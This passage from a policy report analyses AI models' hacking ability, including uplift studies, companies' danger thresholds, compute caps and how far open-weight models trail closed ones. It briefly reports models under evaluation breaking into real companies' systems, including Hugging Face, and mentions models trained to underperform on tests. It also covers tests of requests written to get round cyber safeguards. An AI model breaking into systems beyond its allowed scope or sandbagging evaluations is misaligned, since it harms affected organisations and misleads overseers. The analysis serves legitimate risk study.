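RAND's second study used the same challenges as the trial, which removes one of these differences. But it changed both the model and the way the model was used, so it can't show which mattered more. If the gain came mostly from better models, slowing down training could delay the next one. But a limit on training would not have prevented the gain if most of it came from letting the model run its own commands, because developers could have produced much the same uplift from the old models.

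RAND could find out cheaply by running Opus 4.1 as an agent on the same challenges, using Claude Code, which already existed when the trial began. This would show how much the old model could do without a person limiting it. If it solved nearly all the challenges, the agent software would explain most of the change, and if it failed, the newer models would.

### Live defenders and real criminals

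Neither kind of experiment tested what happens when someone is defending the network. Irregular includes some tasks on avoiding detection, but these are short, separate exercises. Speed would matter much more against a live security team than it does on a test network. If the defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing an intruder in each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 45 per cent chance of remaining undetected for its median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours, would have only about an 11 per cent chance. An agent whose activity was easy to notice would do worse than either.

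Failed attempts also set an attacker back more on a live network. On The Last Ones, a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries, because each try starts afresh. A real company might notice the first failure and close the route before a second attempt. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but they warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. The existing tests also don't measure how much AI helps defenders.

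In July 2026, models under evaluation broke into real companies' systems, so their abilities are not confined to simulations. But nobody planned those break-ins as an experiment, and they don't show how often an agent would succeed against an alert defender or how much it would help a criminal.

The experiments also stop when the attacker reaches the goal on the network. A criminal still has to find buyers for the data or frighten the victim into paying, then move the money without being caught. AI can help with some of that work, as the extortion of 17 organisations showed, but a novice who can break into a company for $168 may still not know how to profit from it.

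## How companies' danger thresholds relate to real uplift

AI companies run tests like these partly to decide when a model needs stronger protection. The leading developers have published frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or hold a model back. These thresholds are useful for policy only if crossing one is related to real uplift. Otherwise a company could take expensive precautions with a fairly harmless model and none with a model that criminals already use.

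### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic define dangerous hacking ability in quite different terms. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, a February 2026 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets out the wording each company used in January.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels:

- High: the model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. It might automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations.
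- Critical: without human help, the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

A hardened system has more than ordinary protection, such as extra barriers that contain an intruder who gets through the first. OpenAI still used this definition of Critical in September 2026.

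Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, sets a single danger threshold for hacking. A model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The additional harm is measured against a world without generative AI. To apply this definition, Google has to judge who would use the model and how much damage they would do, as well as what the model can do.

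In January, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware and large, hard-to-detect intrusions. But the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Anthropic tracked hacking ability without a formal threshold. So no particular test result obliged the company to act at that time.

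### The models that crossed them

OpenAI's models improved quickly in late 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag test in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76 per cent in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach its High level of cybersecurity risk, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

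On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

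In those weeks OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, isolated its test environments and monitored every Astra agent. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. On a set of requests written to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, but it did so because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra longer than that, and restarted the main one on 28 August once new security requirements were in place.

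Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below the danger level to prompt a closer look. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold but not the danger level, according to Google's model card as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April and gave it to selected defenders.

The decision on Astra required a good deal of judgement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts asked the model to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and gave it no ideas of their own. Astra took 29 hours to break a version of the browser that lacked some of the public release's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

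Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra improved greatly on GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether Astra can defeat "many" hardened systems therefore depends on how strictly one reads the definition. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which seems sensible because a false alarm would have delayed it by some weeks and somewhat inconvenienced customers.

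### From a test score to harm

Anyone who treats a test score as a measure of danger assumes that the model would do as well in real networks, that attackers would get hold of it, and that it would help them do more harm. Each assumption can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is.

A score can exaggerate ability if the model has seen the answers. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another that it recalled from its training. OpenAI then wrote a version of the test with flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory was not the whole explanation. Scores can also exaggerate ability because tests tend to give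 the model a clear goal and no live opponent.

A low score can be just as misleading, because the testers may have used poor tools or stopped the model too early, while a determined attacker would keep trying. Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired two tests it had used to judge the High level because recent models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

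Even a very capable model doesn't help attackers if they can't get access to it, can't afford it or already have something as good. But safeguards fail, and a skilled group can combine a model with its own tools to do more than it could with either alone. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most thresholds concern help for people with little skill, and that the frameworks generally don't discuss skilled, well-funded groups, who may be able to do the most harm. A test designed around novices could miss most of what the Russian-aligned campaign gained from AI.

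Attackers' use of AI is also only loosely related to the harm they do. A gang may use AI in an attack it would have made anyway, or lock the files of a company that restores them the same afternoon. But a single break-in at a supplier can expose thousands of its customers, as happened in Japan in November, and a test on one company's network would not reveal that.

These errors can multiply. If the estimate at each of the three steps could be three times too high or too low, the final estimate of harm could be 27 times too high or too low.

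### What the industry agrees on

The Forum's report describes four ways to set a threshold:

- By compute: this is the easiest to measure, but more training compute does not always mean more risk.
- By capability: this is a better guide to risk than compute, but harder to test. It is the most common choice for hacking.
- By outcome: the company describes a particular disaster and asks whether the model could bring it about. Meta, for example, describes the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Realistic scenarios are difficult to write and assess.
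- By risk: the company sets a limit on the likelihood or severity of harm itself, which is the hardest to estimate reliably.

The Forum suggests using compute to choose which models to examine, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its abilities have materially changed. In 2024 Google DeepMind similarly planned to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better algorithms.

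Companies broadly agree on two danger signs: a model that greatly helps non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack alone. They have not agreed on how much help counts as "significant" or what "state of the art" security means. They also do not know which combination of tests would be enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold, so the Forum advises them to weigh several kinds of evidence together.

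The report also leaves open how to compare a little help for many novices with a lot of help for one attacker. This gap matters because most of the documented cases involved familiar methods used on a larger scale.

### Finding the stage that AI makes cheap

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind have a method for connecting tests to attackers' costs. They grouped recorded attacks into seven typical attack chains, looked for the costliest stages (the bottlenecks) and wrote tests for the skills those stages need. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the method as a way for defenders to decide what to protect first. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company used it to test a model with eight challenges covering four skills: reconnaissance, making tools, using tools and avoiding detection.

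Costs determine which attacks are worth attempting. A break-in might cost $50,000 and bring in $30,000 on average. Suppose the attacker pays $40,000 of that cost to an expert who finds the way in and $1,000 to someone who writes the deceptive emails. The attack would still lose money if a model wrote the emails for free. But a model that found the way in for $4,000 would cut the total cost to $14,000, giving criminals who had never bothered with such targets a reason to try.

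A general hacking score would not distinguish between those two models. But the analysis goes out of date as models improve. Once finding a way in is cheap, laundering the money may be the most expensive stage, and further progress at breaking in would help attackers less. The method is also less suited to attacks that are already profitable, where small savings at every stage let a gang attack more victims.

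### More attacks at the same success rate

Expected harm is the average amount of damage over a period:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The invented figures below compare two ways in which AI could increase it.

| | Without AI | AI makes attacks cheaper | AI makes attacks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 200 | 100 |
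| Attempts per attacker | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expected harm | $5 million | $50 million | $10 million |

Harm rises tenfold, an increase of $45 million, when AI makes attacks cheaper, but only doubles, an increase of $5 million, when AI makes them better. Most tests measure how often a model succeeds, so they would detect better attacks but miss cheaper ones, because each cheaper attempt is no more likely to succeed than before.

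Ten times as many attempts would probably cause less than ten times the harm, because attackers would run out of easy victims. If the average chance of success fell to 0.4 per cent, 400 attacks would succeed and cause $20 million of damage, still four times the original harm.

The cost of each success is a better guide to the volume of attacks. Irregular estimated that Astra's successes cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token, so an attacker with a fixed budget could get about three times as many successes with Astra. Companies could include such a measure in their thresholds, as OpenAI once proposed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested rating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later dropped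 the figure, and the paper's authors found no published reason for this. The coding company Magic still has a numerical threshold, and counts a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days as critical.

OpenAI's current High level refers to the scale of operations, so it can cover throughput uplift. But it gives no figure for how large an increase would count.

### Thresholds based on the probability of harm

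Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, object that companies treat a threshold as a line between safe and dangerous when the evidence supports only degrees of likelihood. They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram that assigns a probability to each uncertain fact and shows which facts affect which.

Their own example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. A tiny version, again with invented numbers, has only two facts. There is a 70 per cent chance that a model writes lures as well as an expert. If it does, there is a 40 per cent chance that successful phishing doubles within a year, and if it doesn't, a 10 per cent chance. The overall probability of a doubling is:

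(0.70 × 0.40) + (0.30 × 0.10) = 0.31, or 31 per cent

If a new test raises the probability that the model writes expert lures from 70 to 95 per cent, the probability that phishing doubles rises from 31 to 38.5 per cent. A company that had set its limit at 35 per cent would now have to act. Evidence about phishing also changes the estimate of the model's ability. If phishing did double, the probability that the model wrote expert lures would rise from the original 70 per cent to 0.28 / 0.31, or about 90 per cent.

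A usable network would include many more facts, such as the skill of the attackers, the quality of email filters and the speed at which defenders adapt. Its builders would have to write down every assumption. Critics could then change one and see how much the answer moved, which would be better than arguing about the word "significant".

The numbers are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that experts disagree and that industry reports may exaggerate threats to sell products. Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse of Gemini 3 Pro "highly uncertain" because it lacked data. Cybersecurity has far more incident data than those fields, but investigators seldom record how much AI contributed to an attack.

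Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network would have predicted known cases, including the extortion of 17 organisations and the Chinese espionage campaign. A government should insist on a similar check before using a probability to stop a company's work, because a guess of 38.5 per cent can look more reliable than it is. The network also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

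### Misuse that came first

Serious misuse began before the thresholds were crossed. The extortion campaign and the Chinese espionage both came to light in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute found no formal cyber threshold at Anthropic. OpenAI did not treat any model as High until February 2026. Google has described several state groups using Gemini, yet neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone beyond the alert threshold. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical.

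These dates are good evidence that attackers can do real damage with models below the highest danger levels. Anthropic's September cases, for example, all involved its less capable models. But we can't infer much from one company's threshold about attacks that use another company's model.

The thresholds aren't necessarily too high. Google's is meant for severe harm, and a company that set its threshold at the first useful help to a criminal would have to restrict models that do little more than write good code. But a model below the threshold can still give attackers uplift. It is harder to judge whether the higher levels give useful warning of much worse attacks, because the public has had access to a Critical model for only about three months.

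### Safeguards or a limit on training

When a model crosses a misuse threshold, the frameworks mostly require safeguards. Google DeepMind requires measures such as monitoring and refusals before external release, but explicitly not before internal use or further development. It does require adequate protection for the model's weights. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, which is why it delayed parts of the work on Astra.

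A limit on training would affect only later models, so a crossed threshold can't justify a limit by itself. The case for a limit also requires reason to think that the next model would add a lot of uplift and that safeguards would fail to keep it from attackers. OpenAI's designation of Astra is some evidence that the next model would add a lot of uplift, because it followed a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't establish that safeguards would fail.

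Google's release rules also let it consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Even if that is true of each release, the added risk can build up over time. If each new model raised expected harm by 10 per cent over the one before, seven in a row would nearly double it (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95), though no single release would look alarming. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Measuring every model against a world without AI would avoid this, and Google's definition of the danger level already uses that baseline.

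The strongest reason to stop training after a model crosses a danger threshold is poor security, because thieves can steal a model even if the company never releases it. A company could reasonably pause until it can protect the weights, and this wouldn't require a fixed limit on compute. OpenAI did something similar when it held back its larger training runs, though its main concern was what the models themselves might do.

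Google doesn't think the danger from a model that helps hackers justifies the strictest security. It recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, though it accepts that states might want to steal such a model. It argues that defenders could adapt, including by automating their defences, so stronger security would probably hold back innovation more than is warranted. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April revision, welcomes the new security standard but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. If Google is wrong about how fast defenders can adapt, the first remedy would be to guard the weights better, and halting training would make sense for as long as a company couldn't do that.

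## Whether training compute is a good measure of hacking ability

Companies base their danger thresholds on what a model can do, while the laws in Europe, California and New York base theirs on training compute, measured in FLOP. A rough measure is good enough for a law that only makes developers run tests, since a wrong guess leads to some unnecessary testing. A cap on training needs a more accurate measure, because if compute is a poor measure of hacking ability, the cap will block harmless models and allow dangerous ones.

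### Why regulators count FLOP

The main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before a large training run starts, and such a run is hard to hide. Heim and Koessler (2024) add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that outsiders can check the figure. A company that rents out chips can tell how much computing a customer has used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also harder to game than a hacking test. A developer can train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the skill, but cutting compute to stay under a threshold, while using the same methods, produces a weaker model.

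The evidence mostly suggests that hacking skill comes with general ability. If developers could add it or leave it out separately, limits on training compute would not help. After testing GPT-5.5, AISI warned that hacking skill was emerging from general progress in AI. The model solved 71.4 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives 52.4 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.4.

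Progress over time fits this view. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of task a model could complete four times out of five had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, using results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Because these rates are so close, hacking and general software skills are probably improving for some of the same reasons.

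One developer tried to separate hacking from its model's other skills by leaving collections of exploits, malware code and practical hacking instructions out of the training data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On 50 of Irregular's challenges, the model's hacking ability was still "competent but clearly bounded". Without a second version trained on the excluded material, it is impossible to say how much the filter reduced that ability.

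Heim and Koessler recommend training compute as an "initial filter" for picking out models worth testing, which is a much weaker claim than supporters of a cap need. More training compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, a model that predicts better tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier. Each of these relationships is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

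They conclude that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that regulators should not use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is what a cap does. So the usual defence of compute thresholds supports the present laws much better than it supports a cap.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as the main trigger for a pause, on the grounds that tests can't cover every risk from an advanced system. That argument is reasonable for dangers nobody has thought of, but weaker for hacking ability, which testers already know how to look for.

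### The missing chart

The obvious check would be to plot hacking scores against training compute, but there appears to be no public chart of this for leading models. AISI plots its results by release date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does the same in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen hacking tests into one index. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) also uses release dates, explaining that most leading developers no longer disclose their training compute.

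Release dates are a poor substitute for training compute because methods and data improve while compute grows. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If better methods and data are equivalent to another tenfold increase, the total is equivalent to 40 times as much compute each year. Compute itself then accounts for log 4 / log 40, or about 38 per cent, of the progress on a logarithmic scale. If better methods and data are equivalent to only a threefold increase, the share is log 4 / log 12, or about 56 per cent. A chart of scores over time could look the same in both cases.

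Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's index. Without the training figures, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic achieved this with a larger training run or better methods.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) related compute to scores on general tests, but not on hacking tests. It estimated the best score that developers could expect a model to reach after any further training, given the compute used in its main training run. That score rose smoothly with compute and then leveled off.

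Small models provide the nearest thing to the missing chart. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), researchers gave models of three sizes some extra training on 486 recorded attempts at hacking challenges. The models then solved this share of the test challenges on their first try:

| Parameters | Score after the extra training |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 18.9% |
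| 14 billion | 25.7% |
| 32 billion | 31.9% |

If all three models had originally learned from the same amount of text, the largest would have taken four times as much compute to train as the smallest, so compute clearly helped. But the largest model scored only 22.0 per cent before the extra training, less than the 14-billion-parameter model scored after it, so on this test a few hundred well-chosen examples improved the score more than doubling the size of the model.

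### What a FLOP count leaves out

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, made the best-known case against compute thresholds, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that better data and training methods were letting small models overtake large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She also pointed out that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

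Hooker's comparisons of model size are weaker evidence about compute, because a small model may have been trained on far more text. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training one with 80 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker also overlooks that a threshold is meant as a filter, which can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. They accept that improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but doubt that these will let it catch up with a model that used hundreds of times as much. Even a factor of ten matters a lot for a cap, because the European and Californian thresholds differ by only that much.

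Later work on hacking mostly supports Hooker. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes how researchers turned public records of real vulnerabilities into exercises with answers a computer can check, then used them to train an open-weight model called OpenAegis. The model learned partly from a stronger one, a form of distillation. With an hour per task, OpenAegis succeeded on 58.1 per cent of CyberGym, a test in which a model reads a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash. According to Heim and Koessler, extra training of this kind usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main training run in 2024. Counting it towards a limit would therefore barely change a model's total.

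Other gains need no training. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) tested a program that gives a model strategic advice during an attack on a cyber range. With the model unchanged, its success rate rose from 13.3 to 42.9 per cent and the cost of each success fell from $2.71 to $0.12. In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well as the leading models, though its users had to build more tools and write more instructions for it.

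That result is about finding flaws, but an attacker also has to exploit them. Epoch AI reports that the security start-up AISLE claims some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found much clearer evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead at writing exploits than at finding vulnerabilities. A compute threshold might therefore be a better guide to which models can exploit flaws than to which can find them.

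### Spending more on running the model

A FLOP threshold for training also doesn't account for how long an attacker lets the model work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of tokens brought the same steady gain as on the institute's cyber ranges. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, models succeeded only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

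AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding an average of 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, reaching 60 per cent would take another 5.6 doublings, to about 2.4 billion tokens. That is far more inference, but at the same price per token it would cost around $480, which a criminal could afford.

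A weaker model can't always catch up by using more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the newer models solved harder challenges, and did so more consistently. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress before it ran out of tokens, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

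*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. It adds that a model of GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute. Training compute therefore still matters, but attackers can partly replace it with inference, and a cap on training would give them more reason to do so.

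### How long a cap would delay an ability

Because better methods and data keep lowering the compute an ability needs, developers who obeyed a cap could still reach an ability above it by waiting:

delay in years = log(compute needed now ÷ cap) / log(yearly fall in compute needed)

Suppose training a model with a certain hacking ability now takes 10^27 FLOP, and a cap stops all runs above 10^26. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the cap delays the ability by log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years.

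The threefold figure is an older estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold by comparing the training compute of leading models with their scores on many tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a current best guess of about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how fast developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing ability, which is the relevant question for this example.

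| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year |
| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 7 months |
| 60× (MIRI) | just under 7 months |

The delay is longer for abilities that no developer has reached yet. For example, an ability might need 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, when the largest runs use 10^27. Without a cap, developers whose compute grows fourfold a year and whose methods improve threefold a year would reach it in about 11 months. Under a cap of 10^26, they would need 4.2 years, a delay of about 3.3 years. If methods improved tenfold a year instead, the delay would be 1.4 years.

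These rates come from general tests, and hacking could be different. They also come from a period when training runs were growing quickly, and a cap might slow the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. According to Epoch AI, one of these, the switch from an older design to the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If most progress depends on the size of the run in this way, it would slow once runs stopped growing, and a cap would stay effective for longer than the table suggests.

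That evidence has weaknesses too. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the progress, and the work on CTF-Dojo suggests that good data is valuable for hacking in particular. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large runs because runs kept growing. They might learn to get more out of small runs if a cap were in place for a long time.

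Falling compute needs would also make training runs easier to hide. If an ability needs 10^27 FLOP today and the requirement falls tenfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will be enough in three years. MIRI estimates that a run of that size costs about a million dollars. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it would take 6.3 years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would eventually lose the ability to regulate AI through compute if dangerous models needed so little of it that people could train them on small, unmonitored groups of chips.

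### Other triggers

Regulators could change the number over time, count a different kind of compute, or test the ability itself.

| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on training compute | Very large runs, before they start | Small models with special training, better tools and longer use of existing models |
| Threshold that falls over time | Known abilities that now need less compute | Special training and tools, plus any progress faster than the schedule |
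| Limit on inference compute | Long or repeated attacks through a developer's service | Short attacks and open-weight models on private chips |
| Limit on research compute | Experiments that lead to better methods | Existing models, outside toolmakers and developers too small for the rule |
| Trigger based on tested ability | Dangerous models of any size | Skills the testers fail to draw out and models nobody submits |

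*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) already suggested a formula that would lower the compute threshold as new models did better on standard tests. The difficulty is choosing the rate. Suppose regulators start at 10^26 FLOP and lower the threshold threefold a year, but the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. After two years the threshold is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while an ability that once took 10^26 takes 10^24, well below the threshold. If regulators lower the threshold too fast, they cover many weak models, and small developers bear the costs that Sacks complains about.

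Hooker would instead adjust the threshold so that it always covered roughly the same share of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Adjusting the threshold this way would keep the number of regulated developers manageable. But as models grew, it could rise above the compute used to train some models that were already good enough to help a criminal.

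A limit on inference compute would have to be very strict to affect an attacker. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100 chips could process 100 million tokens with the largest Llama 3.1 model in under an hour and a half. A developer could limit each customer's use of its own service, but programmers with long, legitimate tasks would reach the limit too. The limit would also have to be tightened often. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, so an attempt that costs $10 now might cost $1 or $2 a year later.

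Some evidence suggests that such a limit would hurt attackers more than certain defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending raised scores on hacking challenges but not reliably on a test of investigating intrusions. An agent that had missed an important clue often just ran more searches. The limit would still hurt defenders who use models to look for flaws in their own systems, as it would attackers.

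Of the rules in the table, only a limit on research compute could directly slow the fall in compute needs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances in methods took a lot of compute to develop and test. If a limit on research compute slowed the yearly fall in compute needs from tenfold to threefold, a cap on training compute would delay the ability in the first example by 2.1 years instead of one. A limit on research compute would do little to restrict projects like CTF-Dojo, which need only a small model and a few hundred good examples.

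A direct test of hacking ability would catch such a model if someone ran it, but the rule would have to specify the test closely. AISI's example model scores 5 per cent with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, so a developer could stay under a 20 per cent trigger by choosing the smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report results across a range of budgets. Regulators would also have to say which tools the model may use, and check that the developer hadn't trained it to underperform.

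For hacking, the best arrangement would probably be the one Heim and Koessler describe, in which training compute determines which models are tested and the test results determine the precautions. Its main gap is that it would miss small models trained specifically for hacking. Regulators could narrow this gap by also requiring tests of any model deliberately trained to attack computer systems, whatever its size. This rule would cover published models like OpenAegis, but not models that criminals gave the same extra training in private.

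## How long a limit would keep hacking ability from attackers

If every developer obeyed a cap on large training runs, the cap would delay a new hacking ability by about seven months to a few years. But most attackers never train a model. They use models that others release, sell or fail to protect, so a limit helps only if it delays their access to capable models. They currently get such a model roughly half a year after a leading developer releases one, or sooner if someone steals the developer's model or resells access to it.

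### How far open-weight models are behind

The half-year figure comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Defenders who can use a closed model have a head start until an open-weight model of equal skill is available.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The researchers matched open-weight models with closed models that had a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a model five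 months older.

The gap was wider on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI trusts this result less because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. From both kinds of test, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

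The open-weight models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. So $1,000 would pay for 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro doesn't get as far in each one.

AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The warning was sensible, because every closed model it had matched with an open one was older than those two. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test in July, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

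Moonshot closed much of that distance by the autumn with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October and whose weights it published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger protections. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that on one range Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to rank models this close, but the results do put them in the same class. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

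*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused no requests and that each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model completed Zero Energy, which OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra, can complete. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, a model of that standard will become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. California's proposed cap on research compute would start in April and would not apply to Moonshot's work in Beijing.

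### Why the estimates differ

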